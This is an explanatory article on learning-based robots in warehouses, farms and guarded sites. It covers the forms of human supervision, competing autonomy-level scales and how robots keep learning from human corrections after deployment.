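# Robots That Learn and Work Without Constant Human Supervision: Autonomy Levels and Where Oversight Is Still Required

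## What is a learning-based robot, and what counts as supervision?

A learning-based robot is a machine whose behaviour comes from training, on recorded examples or its own trial and error, rather than from a sequence of motions written by a programmer. Businesses use these robots in warehouses, on farms and for guard duty, sometimes for hours with nobody beside them. Supervision covers any remaining human involvement: driving the robot, approving its moves, watching it, answering when it asks for help, or reading its records afterwards. These activities differ greatly in what harm they can prevent, and a company that describes its robot as "supervised" may mean any of them.

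### Programmed motions and learned policies

A conventional factory robot follows a program. An engineer specifies that the arm moves to one point, closes its gripper and moves to another, and the arm repeats this whether or not the gripper is holding a box. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, use a toaster as their example of such automation, because it runs for a fixed time and burns any bread that browns quickly. In the usage they describe, autonomy begins when a machine senses the state of its surroundings and acts on it, as a toaster would if it measured the browning. Much industrial automation is still not autonomous in this sense. Paul Miller, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?* that most physical automation in factories and logistics either has a human driver or follows laborious instructions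 with almost no room to deviate.

Autonomy does not require learning. Goodrich and his co-authors measure a machine's independence by the share of possible starting situations from which it reaches its goal unaided. By that measure, a thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner gets a perfect score without having learned anything. Learning adds breadth, meaning some competence in situations for which no one wrote a rule.

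This competence comes from a learned policy, software that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual formal definition. The policy takes the current observation *o* (camera images plus the robot's sense of its own joints) and, optionally, an instruction *l*, and produces a probability distribution over the next *k* movements, p(a₁, …, aₖ | o, l). The behaviour is stored in millions or billions of numbers rather than in written rules such as "if the box is crushed, grip lower", so engineers find out how the robot handles crushed boxes mainly by testing it on them.

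Imitation learning is the most direct way to get such a policy. A person performs the task many times, often by driving the robot remotely, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the person's movements from the same observations. But the recordings cover only the situations the person encountered. A small error takes the robot slightly outside them, its next movement is then a bit worse, and the errors compound. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the standard remedy, which is to let the policy run, have a person correct it in the unusual situations it reaches, and add those corrections to the training data.

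Reinforcement learning works from outcomes instead. The robot tries, a reward signal scores the result, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The Shanghai team writes the quantity to maximise as an expected sum over time of

λ₁·(goal reward) + λ₂·(progress) − λ₃·(safety cost) − λ₄·(energy cost),

where the λs are weights that the engineers choose. On real machines this is slow, because every attempt takes real time, wears the hardware and may break something, so developers usually start from imitation. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, did this at the company Physical Intelligence. They note that a policy trained purely by imitation can at best match its demonstrations. Their robots then practised, with people stepping in to correct mistakes, and on some of the hardest tasks the practice more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the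 failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The policy in that experiment was a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. Developers build a VLA by taking a model trained on web data to relate pictures to text and training it further on robot recordings. The idea dates from 2023, when Google's RT-2 output its movements as strings of integers and could pick up the object "that could be used as a hammer", which it had not learned from any robot dataset. Many current models produce smooth bursts of movement instead. One of them, π0, joins a backbone of 3 billion parameters to a smaller component for actions and learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a VLA that runs on the robot itself and adapts to an entirely new body with a few hours of data. The term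 VLA refers to the kind of model, not the training method, and developers train VLAs by imitation, reinforcement or, increasingly, both.

### Frozen policies and policies that change

"A robot that learns" can mean two different kinds of machine, which people often confuse. In the first kind, the maker trains the policy before shipping the robot, and the policy stays the same until the maker releases an update. The second kind keeps learning while it works.

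The first kind is the norm, at least where reinforcement learning is used. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the pattern "train-then-fix" and trace it from game-playing programs to systems that steered balloons in the stratosphere. They think it is a mistake for long deployments, because conditions change while the policy stays fixed. The robot's own actions alter its surroundings, seasons change, motors wear, the owner's goals change, and situations come up that no training set contained. Distribution shift is the general name for the resulting difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those in which it is used.

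Their case for never freezing a policy is weaker for robots than for software. The two commercial successes they analyse are a code-completion tool and Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, where one bad output results in a rejected suggestion or a longer wait. Freezing a robot's policy also means that test results from January still apply in July, as long as the site has not changed much. If the policy changes every night, those results describe only an earlier version.

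There is ground in between. A robot can hold a new shelf layout in memory, or recalibrate its estimate of its own arm, without any change to the underlying model. In *Physical AI* the Shanghai team separates such adjustments from changes to the model's parameters, which call for version control and fresh tests of old skills, since training on a new task can damage an earlier one. The espresso robot belongs here too: its policy changed in rounds, between batches of work, and not after every cup. (How robots learn at work is a subject of its own.)

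### Forms of supervision, from closest to most distant

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that "human in the loop", the stock phrase for human involvement, reassures people without informing them. They are mainly criticizing decision software, and they grant that robotics has real loops, in which a person receives sensor readings and sends back commands. But a person can be informed about a machine without being in control of it, and this older engineering distinction, which they revive, matters for robots too.

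*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, based on what the machine does when the person does nothing. If it waits, it needs the person in order to run. If it carries on, the person can redirect it but isn't needed to keep it running.

In **teleoperation**, a person controls the robot's movements directly, from nearby or from afar. The learned policy is not in control, so its mistakes cannot hurt anybody, but the operator's mistakes, hazards the cameras miss, and connection lag still can. Connected Automated Driving's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, avoids the word "teleoperation" because the literature uses it so inconsistently, sometimes for much looser kinds of remote help.

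When a person supervises by **approving each action**, the policy proposes a grasp and the arm moves only after the person confirms it. The person can stop any action that looks bad when proposed, but approval can't prevent a box from slipping afterward. The robot can also work only as fast as the person approves its actions. This form of supervision weakens as approval becomes routine. Baum and Laux hold that someone who routinely approves everything provides no oversight, even though every action formally requires their approval.

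**Watching with the power to stop** means that the robot acts by default while a supervisor follows along. *Hector UI* (2025) presents control software for rescue robots with a supervisory mode, in which the operator sees the planned path and task list and can pause or stop the mission at any moment. A watcher can prevent trouble that builds slowly, such as a robot heading down the wrong aisle or a stack starting to lean, but may not react in time to faster problems. A cart rolling at 1.5 metres a second covers three metres in the two seconds a person might need to notice and press the stop button. Baum and Laux make the same point with a car's emergency braking, which is over before anyone could correct it. Long, quiet shifts make the problem worse because the watcher must pay steady attention to a process they have no part in.

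**Being on call** means waiting for the robot to request help, whereas a watching supervisor decides when to step in. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025), a study of software agents, describes watching in this way. A robot with a supervisor on call has to detect its own difficulty first, and if it misses an error, nobody finds out until the damage shows.

Robotaxis are a well-documented case. According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Most of them give remote assistance, meaning they answer a question or pick an option and the vehicle carries out the movement. Only a separate team for crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A report on such services from Senator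 Markey's office (2026) calls for much stricter safeguards for remote help when no safety driver is in the vehicle. That seems right, since nobody on the spot can then make up for a late or mistaken answer. On-call help suits a machine that can safely stand still while it waits, but is less suitable for one holding something heavy over a walkway.

**Reviewing records afterwards** means that somebody reads the logs daily or weekly and adjusts settings or orders retraining. The review comes too late to prevent the incidents it finds, but it can prevent later ones. It can also reveal patterns that a live watcher would miss, such as a rack corner that the robots graze once every few nights. Baum and Laux add that a review counts as real-time control if it comes before the output takes effect. A bank can do this with a batch of loan decisions, but a robot hardly can, because its output takes effect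 as it moves.

One robot can be under several of these at once. The rescue robot carries out its mission while an operator watches, and it still stops for human confirmation when it may have found a victim. People also control robots before the work starts, by setting speed limits or closing off areas. This is their only control over events too fast for any human to react to. During those events, protection depends on safety functions, the parts of a machine whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. One example is person detection that automatically stops the robot.

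### Doing the job well and not hurting anyone

Dropping a parcel is a reliability problem, while hitting a person is a safety problem. A robot can have either problem without the other. One that never moves is safe but useless, and one that delivers every parcel on time may do so by turning corners too fast and too close to people.

Published figures mostly concern reliability. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that humanoid robots running Google DeepMind's newest model handled car parts at Mercedes-Benz factories with 96% success in November 2026. At a thousand parts a day, that would mean forty failures, and a DeepMind director said the remaining gap would be hard to close. The 96% figure does not show whether any of the failures endangered someone. DeepMind tested one aspect of safety separately, using 1,500 prompts meant to persuade a robot to do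 something dangerous, and reported a 98.8% safety rate. This test measures resistance to bad instructions, not whether the robot stops for a worker who steps out from behind a shelf.

Training alone also cannot make a reliable robot safe. In the reinforcement-learning sum above, the safety cost is one of four weighted terms, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. *Physical AI* states that such penalties help a policy learn where the risks lie but cannot replace independent limits, collision detection, emergency stops or human takeover.

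A less reliable robot needs more interventions, meaning occasions on which a person has to help, correct or stop it, and each intervention may bring somebody within its reach. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) describes a worker at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, who monitors the machines and sends colleagues over when equipment stops or packages get stuck.

### Warehouses, farms and guarded sites

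How much this matters depends on the setting, and even more on the task. Moving sealed cartons and handling soft bags place very different demands on a robot, even in the same building. Still, the three settings differ in ways that affect how much a robot can do alone.

Warehouses are the most predictable setting. ITPro describes them as well-ordered spaces that change slowly, with defined routes and repeatable work. The Tracy site still employs more than 3,000 people alongside its robots, but they are staff, whom the employer can train. A typical error damages or delays a parcel, though a fault that halts the whole line is far more serious. Lights-out operation, with nobody on the floor, is still a long way off in Miller's view, and it would shift human work to supervision, maintenance and handling exceptions rather than eliminate it.

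Farms usually have fewer people around, but they may turn up where nobody planned for them. The surroundings are much harder to predict because crops ripen unevenly, the ground is rough, and the timing of work depends on the weather. Biology also limits how far mistakes can be corrected. A bruised fruit is lost, and a weeding robot that stands idle during the short weeding period cannot make up the work in the autumn.

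The people at guarded sites are often those a robot's designers know least about. Patrol can take a robot into semi-public space, among visitors and passers-by who have no training and don't expect a machine. At night the same site may be deserted except for the intruder the robot is there to detect. The robot can cause harm both by missing an intruder and by running into a bystander. If it handles nine situations in ten but abandons the tenth halfway, a guard has to finish the job and may have to come from the far side of the site.

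## How are levels of robot autonomy defined?

An autonomy level is a step on a scale of how much of a task the robot does and how much is left to people. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) draws on a review that compared twenty such scales. Some scales measure who makes the decisions or how long a person can look away. Others measure how hard the job is, what the robot can do, or what it has been permitted to do. A robot near the top of one scale can therefore be near the bottom of another, so "Level 4" means little unless the scale is specified.

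### Who decides, and who takes over

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up one of the first scales at MIT in 1978, for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten steps describe how decisions are divided between person and machine. In the version that *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* applies to farm robots, the person does everything at step 1. At step 4 the robot suggests an option and the person is free to choose another. At step 6 the robot gives the person a limited time to veto its choice and acts if there is no veto, and at step 10 it decides and acts alone. Somewhere between steps 4 and 6, the robot stops needing a person's approval to act. Baum and Laux draw their line in the same place, between a machine that waits for a person's response and one that proceeds without it.

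The farm review also splits automation into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out), and a robot can have a different level of autonomy in each. A patrol robot might collect and sort its camera images without help but leave every decision to a guard.

SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, bases its driving levels on who takes over when the system can't continue. Robohub's *SAE defines six levels of driving automation* (2014) lists the levels in SAE's 2014 standard, J3016, as no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full automation (5). For unsupervised work, the important boundary is between Levels 3 and 4. According to Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition (DRAFT)* (2025), a state manual for road signs and signals, a Level 3 system does all the driving within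 its operating conditions but needs a human driver to respond when it signals for help. A Level 4 system keeps driving even if the human doesn't respond. Level 5 covers all conditions that a human driver could manage. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) announced an update that clarified the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support.

A vehicle's driving automation level is not a safety rating. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes that vehicles at any level may have crash-avoidance features. The levels also apply to a single task, driving on roads. A picking arm and a patrol robot have no task in common, so a general scale for robots needs another basis for comparison.

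### Sensing, planning and acting

Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) define levels of robot autonomy by dividing any task into sensing, planning and acting. They define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can do these things, in pursuit of a goal, without external control. At each level, they assign each part to the person, the robot or both. Their ten levels run from manual work to full autonomy. At the level called batch processing, the person and the robot both sense the surroundings, the person makes the plan and the robot carries it out. Under executive control, the person only names a goal, such as a destination. Under supervisory control, the robot does all three parts while a person watches and can override it.

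Defining autonomy by how much of the sensing, planning and acting a robot does itself shows which work is left to humans. A robot that gets stuck and asks a remote worker which way to go hands over part of the planning but still does the sensing and acting. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study from June 2026, still starts from this definition and adds that workers can leave a more autonomous robot unattended for longer. But the scale ignores how hard the task is, so a robot vacuum in an empty room and a harvester in a storm could both count as fully autonomous.

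### Adding the job and the surroundings

Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, argue for rating autonomy on three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. They give the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle and so ranks near the top of a scale that counts only human involvement, but scores very low on the other two axes. ALFUS came out of workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began in 2003 with military and civilian agencies.

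Human independence depends largely on the share of time a person spends interacting with the robot. At level 0, the person drives the robot by remote control. At levels 1 to 3, the person makes the decisions and sets waypoints, which takes 66 to 95 percent of the time. At levels 4 to 6, the person approves decisions, which takes 36 to 65 percent. At levels 7 to 9, the person sets broad goals and the robot reports back, which takes 6 to 35 percent. At level 10, the share approaches zero. The environmental score rises as fewer of the possible moves lead to a solution and as the surroundings become more changeable and risky.

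Adding the three scores together hides differences that matter when choosing a robot. Huang and colleagues give three combinations (in the order mission, environment, independence) that all total 15: 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. A robot that scores 2, 5 and 8 does a simple job with little help, while one that scores 7, 2 and 6 does a difficult job in easy surroundings and needs more help. The working group suspected that any single index would be an oversimplification. It renamed its central idea from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability" and kept "autonomy level" for the human-independence axis alone.

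Gyagenda and Roth object that ALFUS does not characterise tasks and environments properly and that its metrics are too imprecise for mathematical use. Their complaint is fair, because two teams could both list mud and low sun as difficulties in the same field and still give the field different scores. However, the framework includes a useful idea from Huang and colleagues, who propose that risk grows with the gap between the capability a mission requires and the capability the robot has. A basic robot doing a simple job may therefore be less risky than an advanced robot doing a job slightly beyond its abilities.

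A robot's level can also change within a single mission. *MOSAIC* (2026) presents software for mixed teams of robots that work autonomously whenever possible and move to lower levels when they need help. An operator may then pick the exact spot for a measurement, send a robot to a chosen position, or drive it directly. For such robots, ALFUS distinguishes the nominal level from the level at a given moment. A single number in a brochure is presumably the nominal level.

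### Time between interventions

Farmers mostly want to know how long a robot can run before somebody has to walk out to it. Researchers at the University of Illinois and EarthSense, a field-robot company, built an autonomy scale based on that time. No-Till Farmer describes the scale in detail. *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots Through Effective Interaction*, by Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, condenses it to a slide with a short label for most levels.

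| Level | What people still do | Label | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive the robot throughout | None | Not applicable |
| 1 | Follow the robot and keep it in sight | Hands off | 5 minutes |
| 2 | Stay on site and monitor one or two robots, perhaps while doing other work nearby | Eyes off | 1 hour |
| 3 | Oversee many robots and come out to swap batteries, make repairs or rescue one | Mind off | 8 hours |
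| 4 | Help occasionally from a distance, with nobody at the field | Monitoring off | 3 days |
| 5 | Very little, since the robots adapt and improve by themselves | Development off | More than 3 days in the article, no figure on the slide |

The team gives GPS-guided tractors as an example of Level 1. It expects large fleets to become attractive at Level 3, because one person's wages are then spread across many machines. Level 4 robots must find a base station, get a fresh battery and stay connected to a remote helper. This takes more than better software, so a farm can raise its robots' level partly by installing equipment.

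For a robot that works round the clock, the four times correspond to 1,200, 100, 12.5 and about 1.4 interventions per hundred hours, so each step up requires cutting the rate by a factor of roughly eight to twelve. A robot that needs help every forty minutes goes eight times as long without help as one at the five-minute mark, but is still short of Level 2. The times are round numbers that serve as targets, and the team offers no measurements showing that supervision changes in kind at exactly those points. Two of the scale's three originators, Girish Chowdhary and Chinmay Soman, also founded EarthSense. They expect most autonomous robots to mature through these levels, so the scale partly reflects how such a company hopes its products will develop.

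Time between interventions is easy to measure from a logbook, but it is also easy to inflate. Gyagenda and Roth make a similar criticism of California's disengagement rate, which counts how often a self-driving test car hands back control, because a company can lower its rate by choosing the route, the hour and the weather. A field robot's owner can lengthen the time between interventions by sending the robot out only on dry days. The interval also ignores how long each intervention takes. Suppose that two robots each need help once an hour, one for a 30-second click and the other for a 20-minute rescue. Both have Level 2 intervals, but people spend under 1 percent of their time on the first robot and a third of it on the second. The ALFUS measure would show this difference.

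Silent failure is a worse problem. A weeding robot that cuts down seedlings all afternoon without detecting anything wrong does not call for help, so the interval between its calls gets longer. That interval needs to be read alongside a check on the quality of the work.

### Whether learning belongs at the top

Levels 1 to 4 of the Illinois scale describe how long a farm robot can work without help. Level 5 adds a different criterion, that robots learn from their own experience and from robots at other sites, and improve beyond what their designers programmed. Its label, "development off", suggests that the programmer is no longer needed. If the scale is meant to count everyone's labour, including the programmer's, it makes sense to put learning at the top.

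*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) derives a similar order from theory. It describes autonomy as the capacity to make independent decisions, which usually leads a system to learn and modify itself. The highest level is open-ended learning, in which the robot's standing assignment is to learn as much as possible. According to the paper, such robots are useful when the task is vague or the surroundings keep changing, because they can acquire skills their designers did not anticipate.

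But learning and independence from people don't increase together. A robot with a frozen policy may sort parcels for a week unaided, while one that retrains itself every night may still need help every hour. The second robot learns like a Level 5 robot but needs help as often as a Level 2 robot, so the scale has no consistent place for it. Learning can also require extra human attention, as it did when people corrected the espresso robot while it practiced.

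In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) distinguish a robot's ability to adapt and learn from the absence of an operator. They count adaptation during work as "non-deterministic autonomy", the degree to which nobody has specified the robot's behaviour in advance, and list learning from past experience under "cognitive autonomy". They concede that it is unclear how to measure non-deterministic autonomy, since even a very adaptive robot's programming determines what it does in a given situation. In 2007, the ALFUS group discussed whether to include learning in its definition of autonomy and left the question to later workshops.

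Learning should be rated on a separate axis when deciding how much supervision a robot needs. A robot that keeps learning needs closer supervision because each time it changes, earlier test results become less informative. A scale that puts learning at the top suggests that such a robot needs less supervision.

### Grading the permission instead of the robot

Wybe Labs, a company based in Norway and the United States, has proposed a rule to address this worry. Its Levels of Earned Autonomy, a draft from August 2026 that was open for comment until 30 November, sets a lower maximum autonomy level for robots that have more freedom to learn. Eide and Holt (2026) present the scheme in *ARC* on the company's behalf. Wybe Labs is an interested party because it also wrote the certification benchmark whose results would help set a robot's maximum level. Eide and Holt make clear that neither the scheme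 nor the benchmark is an adopted standard.

The draft assigns autonomy levels to "grants", each of which permits one robot to do one class of task at one site. The same machine could hold a high grant in a warehouse and a lower one in a care home, even with identical test results. The levels are teleoperated (A0), assisted execution (A1), supervised task autonomy (A2), conditional autonomy (A3), limited high autonomy (A4) and open autonomy (A5). A grant is provisional at first and becomes "earned" once the robot has logged enough supervised hours with few enough interventions. If performance later falls below the requirements, the scheme suspends the grant and lowers it by one level without waiting for a human decision. A5 has no route to approval. Eide and Holt argue that present evidence cannot support a robot that works without supervision or limits on its operating conditions.

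| How the policy changes | Highest level |
|---|---|
| Frozen, with no updates | A4 |
| Gated updates, meaning tested and versioned releases | A4 |
| On-site learning | A3 |
| Fleet learning | A2, unless each site gates the updates |

The order makes sense because people on site can at least see what a robot learning there has been practising, whereas fleet learning may overnight bring a habit that helped in one building to another where nobody has tried it. The draft has two further axes. The first, human contact, caps physical assistance at A2 with live supervision and clinical actions at A1. The second, surroundings, has separate classes for controlled industrial sites, certified institutions and private households. A good record in an easier class does not count towards a grant in a harder one.

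The exact caps are much less well supported than the general idea. Eide and Holt offer no data showing that on-site learning is safe at A3 and unsafe at A4. They base the contact caps on a study of how older people perceive social robots, which is weak evidence for a safety limit. The three kinds of surroundings also leave out vineyards, car parks and most other outdoor workplaces.

People who work on software agents also distinguish between what a system can do and what it is allowed to do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability and its surroundings. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent has a separate level for each skill. Raising a level requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, but the level falls automatically when quality drops.

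### Levels of capability

Other scales classify the robots themselves rather than what they are permitted to do. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, ranks robots by what they can do well enough to be worth paying for: scripted motion (0), picking and placing (1), moving through the open world (2), low-skill manipulation (3) and delicate tasks that depend on force (4). A factory in Japan where robots build another robot every 80 seconds, with no need for lights, is at Level 0 because engineers scripted all the motions. A five-level taxonomy proposed in The Robot Report in March 2026 sorts robots by how they process information, regardless of how attentive the operator is.

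### Can one number do the job?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, thinks the search for a unified scale is futile. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, published in War on the Rocks, he argues that people use "autonomy" for three independent things: the machine's relationship to its human controller, the machine's complexity, and the kind of decision it automates. A land mine and a toaster are alike on the first two, because neither involves a human once it is set off and both work with a simple mechanical switch. The difference in danger comes entirely from the third. Scharre therefore calls "full autonomy" a meaningless term and suggests asking which tasks a machine does and which a person does. He notes that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already dropped levels.

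Kim and colleagues show how much confusion the word "autonomous" causes among researchers. They reviewed 500 papers on human-robot interaction and found that 238 used the word only as a label. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, which in 178 cases included the absence of an operator. Kim and colleagues propose six forms of autonomy to separate these meanings. Besides the non-deterministic and cognitive forms, these are operational (how little the operator is involved), intentional (how far the robot pursues a goal), shared (how far both take part) and physical (how freely the robot moves and powers itself). The distinctions help to explain results that look contradictory. One study found that more autonomy increased people's trust in a robot, and another found that it reduced trust. Kim and colleagues think the first study varied how much humans intervened, while the second varied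 the robot's mental abilities.

Scales also classify machines poorly. Gyagenda and Roth report a test of ten frameworks on six unmanned aircraft. Four could be used to classify all six, and only one did so without ambiguity. Even that one did not distinguish an aircraft with unsupervised capabilities from one that a pilot flew entirely by remote control.

Defenders of short labels reply that people who buy, fund and regulate robots won't read six scores. The military users whom the ALFUS group consulted wanted detailed metrics for engineers, but also something simple enough to explain to decision makers. The Illinois researchers say their levels are meant to help potential adopters judge whether a robot is ready. California put the driving levels into its draft manual, and *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) credits the standard with giving the field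 a common terminology in its early years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) argues that terminology is changing faster than standards and offers a simple label with two parts, the robot's body and its level of autonomy.

A single autonomy level works tolerably for cars because the task is fixed and people know roughly what driving involves. It doesn't work when a buyer uses it to compare a picking arm with a patrol robot, or when a regulator treats it as a measure of danger. A slightly longer label can avoid much of this problem. Wybe Labs writes a grant as A2/C1/E1/LM1, for its level, human contact, environment and learning mode. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of medical robots, recommends reporting four things for similar reasons: what the robot can do, what its AI recommends, how far the work proceeds without input, and who keeps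 authority.

Gyagenda and Roth's own solution is to pair each level with a degree. The level records which of the capabilities needed for a task the robot has, and the degree records how well it performs them. For the reliability of a capability, they divide the error variance that the task allows by the variance that the robot actually shows:

reliability = σ²(allowed) / σ²(actual), or 0 if the actual variance exceeds the allowed one.

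If a robot driving between vines strays from its line with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, on a task that allows 10, its reliability is 10²/5², or 4. If the grower replants in narrower rows that allow only 4 centimetres, the same robot scores 0. Unlike most scales, this one ties the score to the job, but someone must first set the allowed error for every capability and every site.

### Three robots on three scales

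Suppose a warehouse has a parcel-picking arm at a fenced station. A worker on the floor clears a problem about once an hour, and the arm's policy changes only through tested releases. A vineyard has several robots that drive between the rows and photograph the vines. One supervisor oversees them all. Each robot needs help about once every eight hours, and they all retrain nightly on images from that vineyard. At a business park, a patrol robot does its rounds at night, charges itself and goes three days without help. It also receives updates based on what its maker's robots have learned at other sites, and nobody at the park checks them first.

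| Robot | Illinois level | SemiAnalysis level | Highest Wybe Labs level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel-picking arm | 2 | 1 | A4 |
| Vineyard robot | 3 | 2 | A3 |
| Patrol robot | 4 | 2 | A2 |

The Illinois and Wybe Labs rankings are exactly opposite. The patrol robot runs far longer between interventions, but much of its lead comes from its site, where it drives over flat tarmac past empty offices and seldom meets anything difficult. If the arm makes 600 picks an hour and needs help with one, it gets more than 99.8 percent of them right unaided, and it may well be more reliable per decision. Working faster lowers its score on an hourly measure because each extra pick is another chance to need help.

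The arm ranks lowest on the SemiAnalysis scale because it stays in one place. The other two robots share a level because both navigate and inspect, even though one encounters grapevines and the other encounters strangers.

The Wybe Labs column gives each robot's ceiling, the highest level it could reach, based only on how it learns. Nightly retraining lowers the vineyard robot's ceiling by one level, though the same ability would count towards Level 5 in Illinois. Unchecked fleet updates lower the patrol robot's ceiling by two levels. If the park began to test each update before accepting it, the A2 cap would no longer apply. If all three robots had frozen policies, each would have a ceiling of A4, and its actual level would depend on its record at its own site.

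## How do robots go on learning after they are put to work?

A robot with a frozen policy doesn't learn from its mistakes until people turn them into training data and release a new version. The process is much the same everywhere. The robot works under its current policy and records what its cameras see and how it moves. If it gets into trouble, a person takes over and shows the right movement, or an operator marks the whole attempt as a success or a failure. A central computer pools the records from all the robots, usually adds the original demonstrations, and retrains the policy. Engineers test the new version, release it, and use its mistakes in the next round of training.

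The length of a round varies widely. The espresso robot from Amin and colleagues learned in batches, whereas *SOP* (2026), a system from the robot maker AgiBot, retrains the policy continuously. Robots receive new versions within seconds to tens of seconds and switch to them between attempts, so the policy doesn't change halfway through folding a shirt.

### The supervisor as teacher

Physical Intelligence (2026) describes two companies whose robots supply training data while working for paying customers. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, has a remote team that steps in when a robot has trouble, and each intervention becomes training data for the next model. One of its robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure measures time, people were helping for about 17 minutes in eight hours. Weave, whose robots fold laundry, halved its interventions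 per load once the base model's training included data from Weave's robots. Both accounts come from companies with robots to sell, and the packing figure covers a single shift.

The person who rescues the robot is therefore also its teacher. An owner who removes that person saves a wage but loses corrections for the situations the robot handles worst. Robots also produce fewer corrections as they improve. A robot that needs help every five minutes can produce 288 corrections in a day, while one that needs help every three days produces only one in three days. By then the remaining failures are rare and varied, so the robot gets very few corrections for each kind. A large fleet partly makes up for this by encountering more rare cases. But a supervisor who is only on call corrects just the problems for which the robot requests help, and the robot doesn't learn from mistakes that nobody notices.

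### Why copying demonstrations is not enough

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how badly errors can compound when a policy only copies an expert. Suppose that a task has T steps, that a wrong step costs at most 1, and that the policy chooses wrongly with probability ε in situations the expert would meet. Because the demonstrations don't cover what follows a mistake, one early slip can spoil every later step. There are T steps at which the first mistake can happen and up to T steps that it can spoil, which gives

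expected extra cost ≤ T² × ε.

With an error rate of one per thousand steps, a robot can make up to 10 extra mistakes on a 100-step task and up to 40 on a 200-step task. These are worst-case figures, but on some problems the number of extra mistakes does grow that fast.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert at work and train a first policy on the recordings.
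2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into. In early rounds the expert may make some of the decisions.
3. Have the expert say what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain.
5. Repeat, then keep whichever policy did best in validation.

The training data now include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. With enough rounds, the bound becomes

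expected extra cost ≤ u × T × ε + a constant,

where ε is now the error rate over the situations that the policies themselves encountered. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the 100-step task costs 0.1 extra mistakes plus the constant, and doubling the length only doubles the 0.1.

The guarantee is strong only if u stays small, which it does when a competent person could get the job back on track within a few steps, as with a badly gripped box. For mistakes that nobody can undo, such as dropping a bottle, u can be as large as T, which brings back the squared growth. Corrections are therefore a good way to teach recovery, but they give much weaker guarantees about accidents from which recovery is impossible.

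DAgger was first tested on video games and a handwriting task, where labelling every moment is easy, but doing so is awkward for a moving arm. In 2019 a human-gated version, HG-DAgger, let the person watch and take over only when the policy was about to fail. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) extended learning from interventions to groups of robots with a limited number of human supervisors. *SOP* notes that Fleet-DAgger handled a single task and wasn't designed for today's large vision-language-action models.

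More recent theory strengthens the case against pure copying. The squared bound counts actions as right or wrong, but a robot's joints move continuously and are nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with task length, even in systems that look well behaved. If the physical system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this. In other cases, copying can work if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover the area around the expert's usual path.

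*SOP* compares two ways of improving a model pretrained on half the usual data. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of work with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The three hours are clock time. If four robots worked in parallel, as in the system's other small experiments, that amounts to 12 robot-hours, still far fewer than 80.

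### Practice on real robots

Reinforcement learning on physical arms became practical around 2024, though the research from that year is already dated. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained one or two arms on jobs such as installing computer memory and assembling a shelf. They began each task with 20 to 30 demonstrations. An image classifier then judged each attempt, and a person with a 3D mouse took over when the arm got stuck. The person intervened less often as the policy improved. The resulting policies finished in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for policies that imitated the same amount of human data, but each could do only one narrow job at one bench.

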